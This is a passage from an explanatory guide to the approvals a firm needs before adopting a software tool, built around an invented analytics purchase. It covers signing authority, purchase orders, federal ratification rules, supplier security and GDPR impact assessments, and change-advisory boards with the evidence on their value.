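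Whether an unauthorised signature binds an organisation depends on what kind of organisation it is. In private business, the law often protects a supplier that acted in good faith. Under a rule called apparent authority, courts in England and the United States may hold a firm to a contract if the firm's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe that the employee could sign it. If the invented firm has let its head of data sign several contracts with a supplier and has paid every invoice, it may have trouble escaping the next contract by pointing to an internal approval table that the supplier has never seen. The outcome depends on the facts and the governing law, so an employee who has signed something by mistake should tell the legal team immediately.

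Under the 30-day draft, the team compares suppliers in the first five days, and people often compare software by opening trial accounts. An employee who clicks "I agree" to open one may be accepting the supplier's terms for the firm before anyone plans to sign a contract. A careful plan would specify who may open trial accounts and would keep real customer data out of them.

A US federal agency has more protection, because an agreement made by an official without authority does not bind the government. The supplier may go unpaid unless someone with authority approves the agreement afterwards.

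### From purchase request to paid invoice

A signed contract records what the parties have agreed. The firm's finance staff also need a way to connect each invoice with a purchase that somebody approved, and the purchase order provides it. The typical process has five steps:

1. Finance staff register the supplier, recording its legal name, tax details and bank account. They may check the bank account separately, because criminals sometimes send false payment details.
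2. The employee submits a purchase request with the supplier, the price, the budget to charge and any supporting documents.
3. The people named in the delegation of authority approve the request.
4. The firm issues the purchase order, which has a number for the supplier to put on its invoice.
5. When the invoice arrives, finance staff compare it with the order and with a record that the firm received what it ordered. They pay if all three agree.

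The last step is called a three-way match. The warehouse might confirm receipt of laptops, but software has no delivery to count, so someone on the project team has to confirm that the accounts work. Suppose the order is for 50 users at a total of $60,000 and the team confirms that 50 people have access, but the supplier's invoice is for $66,000 because it includes a set-up fee. Finance staff hold the payment until somebody explains the difference. If the fee was in the contract but the employee left it out of the purchase request, the firm has to amend the order, which may need another approval.

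These steps can be split across systems. Minnesota State, for example, uses one system for contracts and sourcing and another for purchase requests, orders and payments. Where systems are separate, signing a contract in one may not create a purchase request in the other, so the plan needs a separate task for that request. Large purchases may also need documents that take time to prepare. For these, the University of Vermont chart required either a request for proposals, which invites suppliers to compete, or a form justifying the use of a single supplier.

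No known benchmark covers how long supplier registration or a purchase order takes. Registration can't finish until the supplier returns its forms, but the team can ask for them while the lawyers are still negotiating, provided that nobody tells the supplier the deal is done. Small purchases may not need a purchase order, as at GitLab. *FAR Overhaul* encourages agencies to let the employees who will use a product buy it themselves when the purchase is very small and they have written authority.

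Drafts often contain clues that the purchase order is missing. The first mention of payment may be "pay invoice" near the end, with no earlier step to request a purchase order. A "kickoff call with vendor" may be scheduled for the day after the contract is signed, even though the firm has never bought from that supplier.

### Whether the order comes before the signature

Issuing the purchase order after the contract is signed, as GitLab does, protects the firm's negotiating position. A supplier that receives an order while the lawyers are still discussing liability may reasonably think the firm has accepted its terms, which leaves the firm's lawyers with less leverage. A later order can also quote the final price and terms, so finance staff are less likely to find a mismatch.

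A firm may have good reasons to issue the purchase order before signing the contract. Its finance system may reserve the money only when someone creates an order, and the signer may need to know the money is reserved. Royal Roads University and the federal government both require funds to be available before anyone makes the commitment, although neither requires a purchase order to reserve them. Simple purchases may have no separate contract, because the order carries the firm's standard terms and the supplier accepts them by delivering.

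Some firms avoid the conflict by creating the order internally, which reserves the money, and sending it to the supplier only after the signature. A plan with a single line for "purchase order" doesn't separate these steps. A better plan gives separate dates for approving the request and sending the order, and makes the supplier's start date depend on whichever event the firm's rules require.

### When work starts without authority

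If a supplier starts work before the purchase order exists, its invoice has no order to match. Finance staff can't tell whether anyone approved the purchase, so they return the invoice or ask the team for an explanation. The employee then submits a purchase request for work already done. By then, the firm may owe the money even if the approver refuses. Meanwhile, the supplier is waiting for payment and may stop work.

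US federal agencies have a formal procedure for this situation. An unauthorised commitment is an agreement that does not bind the government only because the official who made it had no authority to do so. Ratification is the later approval of that agreement by an official who does have the authority. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an agency may ratify a commitment only if it meets all six of these conditions:

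- The government has accepted the goods or services, or has otherwise benefited from the work.
- The ratifying official has authority to enter into the contract.
- The contract would have been proper if an authorised contracting officer had made it.
- The contracting officer who reviews the case finds the price fair and reasonable.
- That officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees.
- Funds are available now and were available when the commitment was made.

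Suppose a federal employee followed the 30-day draft and, to save time, had a supplier start configuring the tool on day 6 without the required approvals. Before the agency could pay for that work, a contracting officer would have to review the price and recommend payment, a lawyer would have to agree, and a senior official would have to ratify the purchase. This would take longer than the approvals the employee skipped and involve more senior people. The ratifying official is normally the head of the contracting activity, and agencies may not delegate the decision below the chief of the contracting office.

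A failure to meet the condition on funds is especially hard to fix later. If the agency had no uncommitted money on day 6 but received some on day 20, it could then pay the supplier, but the commitment would still fail the test because the test depends on what was available on day 6. Commitments that fail may go through a separate claims process, with no guarantee that the supplier gets paid.

An article on LexBlog explains that an official who ratifies expressly must have the necessary authority and know all the relevant facts, but that ratification can also be implicit, without a signed decision. A supplier might therefore argue that senior officials accepted the work by their conduct, though it may have to establish this in a dispute to get paid.

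The rule is currently numbered *1.602-3 Ratification of unauthorized commitments* (2026) in the codified regulation that took effect on 13 March 2026, and section 1.405 in the rewritten text. Unlike the rewritten section, the codified version has a seventh condition, that the ratification must comply with any further limits the agency sets. It also covers benefits the government has yet to receive and lets agencies do without the lawyer's agreement.

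Virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten text, which the FAR Council posted as a set of model deviations (authorised departures from the codified rules), according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security adopted the new Part 1 through its *FAR Class Deviation 25-04 for FAR Part 1*. In June 2026 the council proposed making the new Part 1 permanent, according to the law firm Schwabe in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, but Wiley found no date for final rules in the proposals that followed in September. Someone planning a federal project should check which version their agency uses and expect older guidance and training material to cite 1.602-3.

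None of this binds a private firm, which can decide for itself how to deal with an employee who lets a supplier start early. But its finance director would probably ask many of the same questions, including whether the price was fair and whether the money was available at the time. The employee should gather those answers before submitting the late purchase request, and should ask the supplier to stop work until the firm decides.

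## Security and privacy assessment

A firm that has the money for a tool and acceptable contract terms may still be unable to use it safely or lawfully. The security assessment covers whether the supplier and its connection to the firm's systems are safe. The privacy assessment covers whether the planned use of personal data is lawful and proportionate, meaning the firm uses no more data than its purpose justifies.

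A project can pass a security review and fail a privacy review, or the reverse. Suppose a firm wants to upload ten years of customers' dates of birth for a report that needs only age groups. Even if the supplier protects the data well, the firm has no good reason to share it. Now suppose the tool needs only daily order totals, which identify nobody, but requires an administrator's password for the live order system. Security staff would have many objections to this, even though a privacy specialist would have few.

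### How security staff review a supplier

A review usually begins with an intake form, where the employee describes what the tool does, what data it will hold and which systems it will connect to. Security staff use the answers to put the request in a risk tier. A drawing tool that holds no company data may need only a quick check, while a tool with customer records and a live connection would normally go in the top tier. A wrong answer on the form leads to the wrong review. For example, an employee who writes "no customer data" because the trial uses sample records may get an approval that doesn't cover the real project.

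For the higher tiers, security staff send the supplier a questionnaire, which typically covers encryption, which of the supplier's employees can see customers' data, how soon the supplier reports a breach and which other companies it relies on. The answers are the supplier's own claims, so reviewers also want independent evidence. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Reviewers check that the report is recent and covers the product they are buying, and note any exceptions the auditor found. Suppliers often share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so the plan may need a small legal task before the review can start.

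Suppose the report shows that some of the supplier's former employees kept their access for weeks after they left. The firm could insist that the supplier fix this before anyone signs, reduce the possible harm by leaving phone numbers and addresses out of the upload, or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, someone with the authority to do so should record the reason, any conditions and a review date. The project manager is a poor choice for this because they want to launch on day 26.

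A security finding can also change the contract, for example by adding a deadline for the fix, so the review results are most useful while the lawyers are still negotiating. A plan with the questionnaire going out on day 6 and "security approved" on day 8 works only if the supplier answers at once and nobody finds a problem.

### Screening for high-risk uses of data

Which privacy laws apply depends on where the firm and its customers are. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations in the EU and many elsewhere that sell to people there. In this example, the invented firm has customers in the EU. Under the GDPR, the firm is the controller because it decides why and how to use their data. The supplier is a processor because it handles the data on the firm's behalf.

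The privacy specialist first asks whose data the tool will hold, what the firm wants to do with it, who else will receive it and how long the firm will keep it. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)* calls this screening a threshold analysis, because it determines whether the firm must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a longer written assessment of the risks to the people whose data the firm uses.

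Under Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the controller must carry out a DPIA when its use of data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three cases in particular:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
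- large-scale use of especially sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions and offences
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place open to the public

National regulators must publish lists of other kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and they may publish lists of kinds that don't. EU guidelines add nine criteria, including large-scale processing, scoring individuals and combining separate data sets. A project that meets two of them usually needs a DPIA.

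The analytics tool may or may not need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). If it matches the purchases of 200,000 named customers with their website visits, it probably meets the criteria on scale and on combining data. If it also predicts which customers will leave, it meets the scoring criterion too. A tool that counts orders per month from a short customer list may meet none of the criteria. If so, the firm should record why it did not need a DPIA, which completes the privacy assessment.

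### What a DPIA contains and who decides

Article 35 requires at least four things in the assessment:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
- the measures that will address those risks, including security measures

The fourth item connects the two reviews. The privacy specialist can start the DPIA during the security review, but can hardly finish it before seeing the security staff's findings.

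The project team has to supply much of the description. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft form for these assessments in March 2026. Its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has fields for processors and their subcontractors, the planning of the processing, the data involved and any secondary uses. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* reported that the draft was open for comment until 9 June 2026 and that most organisations already have their own templates. The privacy specialist can't guess the facts these forms require, so the plan should give someone on the team the job of filling them in, whichever form the firm uses.

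The controller must also seek the advice of its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. The DPO monitors the firm's compliance but, as Helbing points out, only advises, and the controller remains responsible. A line such as "DPO reviews DPIA" therefore covers the advice but not the decision, so the plan should also name the person who decides for the firm. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, which could mean a short customer survey and another wait.

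The assessment must come before the processing. At the invented firm, processing begins when the team loads the first real customer record into the tool, which could be on day 6, so the launch on day 26 is much too late as a deadline. Nobody at the firm can waive this requirement by accepting the risk, as they might with a weakness in the supplier's security.

One data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can cover similar operations with similar risks, so the firm may be able to rely on an earlier one. The firm also has to review the processing when the risk changes, for example if the supplier adds, a year after launch, a feature that scores customers.

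The screening rules may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, backed common templates and a single EU-wide list of high-risk processing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two could negotiate a final text. Until they agree on one, planners should keep using their national regulator's list.

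### When the firm must consult the regulator

Sometimes the DPIA shows a high risk that the firm cannot reduce enough. Article 36 then requires the firm to consult the regulator before it starts. (The article refers to a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which could describe almost any DPIA. Helbing gives the usual reading, that the duty applies when a high risk remains despite the measures.)

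If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks from receiving the request to give written advice. It can extend this by six weeks for a complex case, but must tell the firm within one month. It can also pause the deadline while waiting for information it has requested.

Eight weeks is 40 working days, longer than the whole 30-day draft. If the invented firm sent its request on day 16, the regulator would have until day 55, or day 85 with the extension, and later if it paused the review period. Most projects never reach this stage, so a planner doesn't need to add 40 days to every schedule. A note that the DPIA could lead to a consultation is enough until the privacy specialist has reviewed the facts.

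Article 36 sets a deadline for the regulator to give advice when it objects, and *Prior Consultation*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes the commission's replies in the same way. The planner should therefore not expect a letter of approval after the consultation. Nothing in the article makes the regulator's silence count as permission. The firm would still have to decide whether to go ahead, and the regulator could still act against it later.

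### The contract with a processor

The supplier's contract needs specific data terms. Article 28 of the GDPR lets a controller use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. The security review supplies much of the evidence for those guarantees, and a certificate under a scheme approved for the GDPR can be one element of that evidence.

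The contract must be in writing, which can be electronic. It has to describe the processing, including its purpose and duration, and must require the supplier to:

- use the data only on the firm's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise
- bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality
- take the security measures the GDPR requires
- follow the rules on hiring other processors
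- help the firm answer people's requests about their data
- help the firm with its own duties on security, breaches and DPIAs
- delete or return the data at the end, as the firm chooses
- provide the information the firm needs to show compliance, and allow audits

The supplier may not pass the data to another processor, such as a hosting company, without the firm's written authorisation. If the firm gives a general authorisation, the supplier must tell the firm about new subcontractors so that it can object. Someone at the firm has to receive and read those notices after the project ends, but plans that stop at launch rarely have anyone assigned to do this.

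A supplier has no duty to help with the DPIA until it signs the contract, but the firm may need its answers before then. The team should ask for them while it is still comparing suppliers, when each supplier has a reason to reply quickly.

The terms on instructions deserve a close look for AI tools, because a supplier that uses customers' data to train its own models may be using it for purposes the firm never set. Under Article 28, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The firm would then have to ask whether it was entitled to share the data for that purpose.

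### How a change of facts changes the reviews

Two facts about the invented project do most to determine the reviews it needs. The customer data leads to both, and the live connection adds to the security review because an attacker who broke into the supplier might use it to reach the firm's own systems. A different design could need less:

| Design of the project | Supplier security review | Privacy assessment |
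|---|---|---|
| Customer records and a live connection, as planned | Full review | Screening, and probably a DPIA |
| Customer records that staff upload by hand | Full review, but no connection to check | Screening, and probably a DPIA |
| A live connection that carries only stock levels | Full review | Screening only |
| Monthly sales totals that staff upload by hand | Quick check | Screening only |

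These results are likely under common rules, but a given firm may be stricter. Even in the last row, the tool would probably hold the names and email addresses of the employees who use it, so the firm may still need a processor contract.

Replacing customers' names with numbers is not enough to move the project down the table. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The analytics supplier is a processor, so the numbered records would still count as personal data. Removing the names lowers the risk, which might affect the DPIA, but the firm would still have to screen the project.

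If the team only wants to see sales by region, it could drop the customer records and avoid the data protection impact assessment. A planner should raise this before choosing a supplier, because the team may otherwise pay for features it can't use.

### How firms review requests for AI tools

The IT leaders who spoke to Hurley raised security, privacy and business questions. Dave Shanker, managing partner of STS Consulting, wants to know where the data goes and whether the supplier trains AI on it. For an agent, he also looks at what it can access, what it could do without a person's approval and how much damage it could cause. These questions would matter if the analytics tool came with an agent that could change orders in the live system. The firm could limit the damage by giving the tool read-only access to the data.

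Firms differ on who decides. Shanker gives the final decision to the chief information officer, with a strong veto for the security team. Andy Boettcher, chief information officer of the consultancy DoubleTrack, would leave it to an expert on the IT team, within rules senior executives have set. He also now asks how the requester will check that the tool still works well after six months. Akeel Mohamed of BGO, a property investment firm, considers cost, value, data security and the effect on the workforce. Some tools then need a separate security audit. A plan that names only "IT" as the approver would be too vague at any of these firms.

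Their estimates are the best available guide to lead times:

| Request | Lead time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tool | A couple of working days | Thiago Ferreira's rule of thumb |
| Full review | Within two weeks | Thiago Ferreira's rule of thumb |
| Security audit, when the supplier has detailed documentation | One or two weeks | Akeel Mohamed's experience at BGO |

Ferreira's low-risk route could include tools that don't use sensitive data or connect directly to company systems. The invented firm's tool does both, so it would need the full review. If the team sent a complete request on day 6 and the review took ten working days, the decision would come on day 15. Under the draft, the team would already have connected the tool and loaded the data by then.

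These figures come from a few people, and Ferreira's are more targets than measurements. Mohamed warned that a slow supplier can lengthen an audit. No known benchmark gives the lead time for a DPIA, so the planner has to ask the privacy specialist.

Reviewers also have more requests to handle. Hurley cites a report by the security company Netskope in which the average number of AI apps in an organisation rose from six to eight in a year. Shanker tries to give at least a status update within 48 hours, because employees who expect a long wait may start using the tool on their own. Michael Leland of Island, an AI governance company, also warned in IT Brew's *How to say ‘no’ to an AI mandate from the top* that a flat refusal pushes people towards free and open-source tools. His company benefits if firms worry about this, but the concern is reasonable. If the plan includes a realistic review date,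 the team at least knows roughly how long it will have to wait.

### What happened when the assessment was missing

The Dutch data protection regulator fined the credit card company International Card Services (ICS) €150,000 in December 2023 because it had not carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2024) records. The assessment was due in 2019, when ICS started to identify its Dutch customers digitally. According to Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2183*, the checks covered about 1.5 million people and included pictures of them.

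According to Inside Privacy's *Dutch SA sanctions credit card company*, the regulator found that the project met two of the nine EU criteria because it was large in scale and used sensitive or very personal data, including copies of details from identity documents. The invented firm's tool would hold less sensitive data, but it could still meet two criteria, such as scale and the combining of data.

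Another kind of risk review does not replace a DPIA. Spain's regulator fined the football club FC Barcelona €500,000 over the face and voice recognition it used to update its membership records, according to datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*. The club had already done a risk analysis. Iusport's commentary on the decision, *El ilícito uso de la biometría para el censo del FC Barcelona*, argues that the quality of that analysis did not matter because this kind of processing needed a DPIA anyway. A firm could make the same mistake by treating a completed security questionnaire as its privacy assessment.

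A weak DPIA can also stop a project that is already running. The Spanish regulator fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 because its DPIA did not show that facial recognition at airports was necessary and proportionate. The regulator also temporarily suspended the processing, according to the law firm CMS. *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (Majorca Daily Bulletin, 2025) reported that Aena said there had been no security breach. Aena (2025) called the alleged breach of the rules formal and the fine disproportionate, and said it would go to court.

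All three organisations were checking people's identities, and two used biometric data, so their fines are a poor guide to what an analytics project might face. For most project plans, a suspension is the more relevant risk. The firm would keep paying for a tool it could not use while it did the assessment it should have done first.

### How these faults look in a draft

A "security testing" task in a draft usually covers what the team has built or configured, though its name can make the draft appear to cover security. Testing might show, for example, that sales staff can open reports meant only for managers, but it would reveal little about how the supplier's employees handle data on servers the firm never sees. It also needs a working tool, so it normally happens after the contract is signed. The supplier review should happen before then, because a bad result should stop the firm from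 signing, not just delay the launch as a failed test would.

AI-drafted plans often cover privacy with a single line in the launch phase, "ensure GDPR compliance." This compresses the sign-off into a line that names no decision or approver, and it comes too late. Moving the line to day 21 would put it before the launch but still after the team had loaded the data. The team could use invented records for configuration and early tests, and load real ones only after the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is finished.

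Similar abbreviations can hide an omission. A "DPA" in a plan is usually a data processing agreement, the contract that Article 28 requires, and signing one does not complete a DPIA. "Supplier has SOC 2" means only that a report exists. Someone at the firm still has to read it and decide whether to approve the supplier.

For the invented firm, clearer entries might read "The head of security receives the complete request on day 6 and decides on the supplier by day 15. Nothing is signed before the decision" and "The operations director decides on the DPIA, with advice from the data protection officer. No real customer data goes into the tool until the decision". The second entry has no date yet because the privacy specialist has to supply the lead time.

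## Change approval before release

Even with a signed contract, a purchase order and both assessments, the invented firm might not be ready to connect the analytics tool to its live order system. Other teams depend on that system every day, and a faulty connection could slow it down or stop customers from ordering. Somebody therefore has to decide whether and when the connection may go ahead.

Many IT departments take their terms for this from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* explains that ITIL defines a change as adding, altering or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. Connecting the tool would count as a change even if nobody touched the order system's code, because the tool's requests for data could slow the system down.

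According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, "change enablement" is still ITIL's name for assessing risks, authorising changes and scheduling them in Version 5, announced in January 2026. Many firms still say "change management", which can mislead a reader of a draft plan because ITIL has a separate practice called organizational change management, which deals with the human side of a change. A "change management" line in a draft may therefore cover only training and announcements, with no approval to change a live system.

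### What a change request contains

The approver works from a change request, a document that describes the change and how the team will carry it out. UNT System's *Change Enablement*, a standard for a group of Texas universities, lists more than 20 items for it. Five of them matter most to a planner:

- Scope: what will change, and which other systems it could affect. The firm's website and warehouse might both use the order database.
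- Risk: how likely the change is to fail, and how much harm a failure would do.
- Test evidence: what the team tested, where, and with what result.
- Rollback plan: how the team will restore the old arrangement if the change fails.
- Time window: when the work will start and end.

UNT System rates risk by combining the likely impact with the chance of success. A high-impact change to a critical service is high risk if the team has never done it and hasn't tested it, but low risk if it has worked before and passed full testing. A team can therefore lower a change's risk rating by testing it, which may also shorten the approval.

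The 30-day draft schedules the tool's connection for days 6–15 and testing for days 16–20, so the team would have no test results when it needed approval for the connection. The team would have to test on a copy of the order system first, then submit the request, and connect to the live system only after the decision.

Brigham Young University (BYU) warns that incomplete or vague fields are the most common reason its board rejects changes. Under the model rollback plan for a database upgrade in BYU's *Change Toolkit*, the team returns to the previous version if more than 5% of requests fail within ten minutes. A plan that said only "We will undo the change if there are problems" would leave people arguing about whether the problems were bad enough.

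### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes into three types, and the type determines how long the approval takes.

| Type | Meaning | Example at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A low-risk, routine change with a documented procedure and approval in advance | Renewing the tool's password for the order system |
| Normal | Any change that needs its own assessment and approval | Connecting the tool for the first time |
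| Emergency | A change that can't wait, usually to fix or prevent a serious failure | Disconnecting the tool because it is blocking customers' orders |

A new kind of change needs approval before it counts as standard. At BYU, the team must submit it for the board's approval at least five business days before the work. If the invented firm expects to connect several more systems to the tool, it could request standard status for these connections after the first one goes well.

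Emergency changes still need somebody's approval. The University of Illinois' *Technology Services, Change Management Documentation* lets them go ahead without the board's prior approval, but the owner of the affected service must agree first and the board reviews them afterwards. UNT System requires one approval from an emergency board, and the change manager must document that approval within 24 business hours of the work.

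Emergency approval is an exception for outages and security problems, so a plan can't rely on it to meet a launch date when a change is late. A team at Illinois that misses the deadline for a normal change can email the board to ask for an early review, but it may not start the change until the board approves it.

### The board and its calendar

A change-advisory board brings together people who would notice different problems. BYU's board includes members from networks, security, data, operations and other areas, as well as representatives of faculty and student systems. One of them might know that another team plans to work on the same database on the night of a proposed change.

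Some change advisory boards, including those at BYU and UNT System, approve changes as well as advising on them. Under ITIL 4, according to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a designated "change authority" makes the decision and may ask a board for advice on high-impact changes. ITIL 4 also encourages firms to move authorisation closer to the work, for example to a colleague's review or automated tests. The planner has to find out which arrangement applies at each level of risk. At BYU, a low-risk normal change needs two business days' notice and a manager's approval, while medium- and high-risk changes go to the board, which meets weekly.

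Boards usually set a deadline for requests so that members have time to read them. At Illinois the deadline is normally noon on Monday, and members have until noon on Tuesday to approve or reject the requests. The board at Washington University in St. Louis meets on Wednesdays at 10 a.m., and WashU IT requires teams to present a change by the meeting in the week before the work. A change approved on Wednesday can therefore go live on the following Monday at the earliest.

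Notice to users can require more lead time than approval. BYU wants campus-wide announcements two to three weeks before a change, but its board can approve a change as late as the week before. A team that waited for that last meeting would have to announce the change before the board approved it. For a change that users will notice, the plan needs an earlier board date.

### How long a request waits

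Suppose the invented firm's board meets every Thursday at 10 a.m. and accepts requests until 10 a.m. on the Monday before. When the team drafts its plan, it can't tell when its request will be ready, so it treats every moment of the working week as equally likely.

First the request waits for the next cut-off. If the team finishes just before 10 a.m. on Monday, that wait is almost zero. If it finishes just after, the wait is almost five working days. The average is halfway between, at 2.5. The request then waits three more working days for the meeting, whenever it arrived:

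average wait = 5 ÷ 2 + 3 = 5.5 working days

For another board, the planner can halve the number of working days between meetings and add the days from cut-off to decision. A fortnightly board with the same cut-off gives 5 + 3 = 8 working days. The Illinois timetable gives 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 working days.

| Request to the invented firm's board | Working days until the decision |
|---|---|
| Ready just before the cut-off | 3 |
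| Ready at a random time | 5.5 on average |
| Ready just after the cut-off | Almost 8 |
| Ready at a random time, sent back once and resubmitted by the next cut-off | 10.5 on average |

An hour's delay on Monday morning can therefore postpone approval by a week. A rejection can postpone it by more than a week, because the next cut-off comes only two working days after the meeting. If the team needs three days to repeat a test, it misses that cut-off too and the average rises to 15.5.

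The 5.5-day average is calculated rather than measured from real boards. Teams that know the cut-off often work towards it, which would shorten the average. The figure is useful while the request date is unknown, including in a recalculated version of the 30-day plan. Once the team knows that date, it should count the days using the board's calendar.

### Freeze periods

During a change freeze, a firm allows no ordinary changes to its live systems, usually because a failure then would be especially harmful. A retailer might have a freeze before Christmas, and a finance department might have one at the end of the year. Fredonia's *Infrastructure Security Office (ISO) Change Management Process* lists a university's freezes around the start of each semester. The autumn freeze runs from the last week of summer through the first week of classes.

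If the board approves the connection on Thursday for release the following Monday, but a freeze of ten working days starts that Monday, the release has to wait until the freeze ends. The firm would pay about $2,300 in subscription fees for those two weeks without being able to use the tool as planned.

Missing the cut-off just before a freeze delays a release even longer. Suppose the team wants to release on the last Friday before the freeze but submits its request an hour late on Monday. Even if the board meets during the freeze, the team can't release until the first Monday afterwards, 11 working days later than planned.

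A planner needs the actual dates of a freeze, not the average delay it causes. In a year of 250 working days, a ten-day freeze would catch 4% of randomly timed releases and delay each of those by five days on average, or 0.2 days across all releases. Adding 0.2 days to a plan would not cover the delay to a launch that falls during the freeze.

### The case against approval boards

Many software specialists believe that these boards slow releases down without making them safer. A hundred changes a year at the invented firm would wait a combined 550 working days for decisions. To avoid some of the wait, teams combine several small changes into one large release. If that release fails, they have more possible causes to check and more to undo. Board members may also never have worked on the system they are making decisions about.

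The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that studies how organisations develop and release software. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people reported how often their organisation released changes to the main application they worked on, how long a finished change took to go live, what share of changes caused failures and how quickly the service recovered. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four groups, from elite performers (20%) to low performers (12%).

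DORA then compared those results with how organisations approved changes. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change-advisory board, or from a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. It also found support for the argument about large releases, since more approvals were linked to slower delivery and bigger, less frequent releases, and these were linked to more failures.

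The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and that in some firms the board had never rejected one. The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

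Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes another survey, which found no correlation between sending every change to a board and availability, business results or failure rates. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a summary of a conference talk that year, reports that the restaurant chain Wendy's found its board was the main constraint on releasing software and greatly simplified its approvals. This is the company's own account, and Google Cloud was its partner in the project.

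### How far the evidence goes

DORA's survey shows a correlation, although DORA describes it as a "negative impact". Organisations may create boards because their systems are unreliable, and DORA itself says that they often respond to problems by adding approvals. Size may also explain part of the result. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy processes and partly to tightly connected systems. Such systems would cause problems even without a board.

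The respondents also reported their own results, and more than half worked in software development or operations. They may find boards more frustrating than the people who handle outages do. Most of them release changes to the same application repeatedly, whereas the invented firm wants to connect one purchased tool. A wait of 5.5 days is a much smaller burden for a team that faces it once than for one that releases every day.

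A board that reviews requests carefully can also have a high approval rate. Teams may prepare better because they know a board will read the request, and a change manager may send weak requests back before the meeting. At BYU, the expected outcomes are approval and approval with modifications, so a board could improve many plans while rejecting few.

The FCA's review also contains evidence for careful control. Changes caused 24% of the high-severity incidents that affected customers in 2019, Simmons & Simmons report. Major changes led to incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes, according to Out-Law News. Firms with longer-established governance arrangements tended to have higher success rates, Regulation Tomorrow reports. Forrester found a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability. Together, the studies are evidence against sending every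 change to a board, but they don't support releasing changes without control.

No later DORA finding on approval boards is known, and DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. DORA's 2025 report drew on nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*), but its subject was AI-assisted software development. It found that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Critics and supporters of approval boards could both use that result, since more changes would lengthen a board's queue and less stable changes would give it more problems to catch.

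### What the standards require

Firms can't simply drop change control. Laws and industry standards on financial reporting, payment cards and medicines call for it, and the people who write them commonly favour traditional, heavy processes, according to IT Revolution, a publisher specialising in this field. Internal auditors also check change control, and The IIA's *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026) is a current guide for doing so.

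Whether a firm needs a board is a separate matter. One of the most detailed standards is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies use it, and so do many other organisations. Its control CM-3, which FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces, tells an organisation to:

- decide which types of change it will control
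- review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it, with explicit regard to security and privacy
- document the decisions and keep records of the changes
- monitor the process and oversee it through a "configuration change control element" that meets when the organisation specifies

The organisation chooses what that "element" is. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* quotes NIST's accompanying discussion, which mentions change-advisory boards as part of such processes, but the control itself doesn't require one. UNT System, which cites the Texas version of CM-3, uses a board.

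A firm could meet much of CM-3 through peer review, where a colleague checks and approves each change. At the invented firm, one engineer might write the code for the connection and another might review it. Automated tests would then run on a copy of the order system. The release software would block the change until it passed the tests and the reviewer approved it, and would record who approved what. An optional addition to CM-3 describes the same kind of automatic block. Peer review enforced this way also provides segregation of duties, because nobody can release their own work alone.

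Review by two engineers would not be enough for FedRAMP's two stricter classes of cloud service, where the group that oversees changes must include security and privacy representatives. If the team connects the tool through the supplier's settings page, there may be no code to review, and a second person would have to check the settings against a written list. The team also needs automated tests in place first, and the FCA's *Implementing technology change* found that financial firms still relied heavily on manual testing.

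DORA criticizes boards that approve individual changes, but it would keep boards for coordination between teams and for decisions with a business trade-off, such as whether to launch sooner at a higher risk.

### A missing board and an unnecessary one

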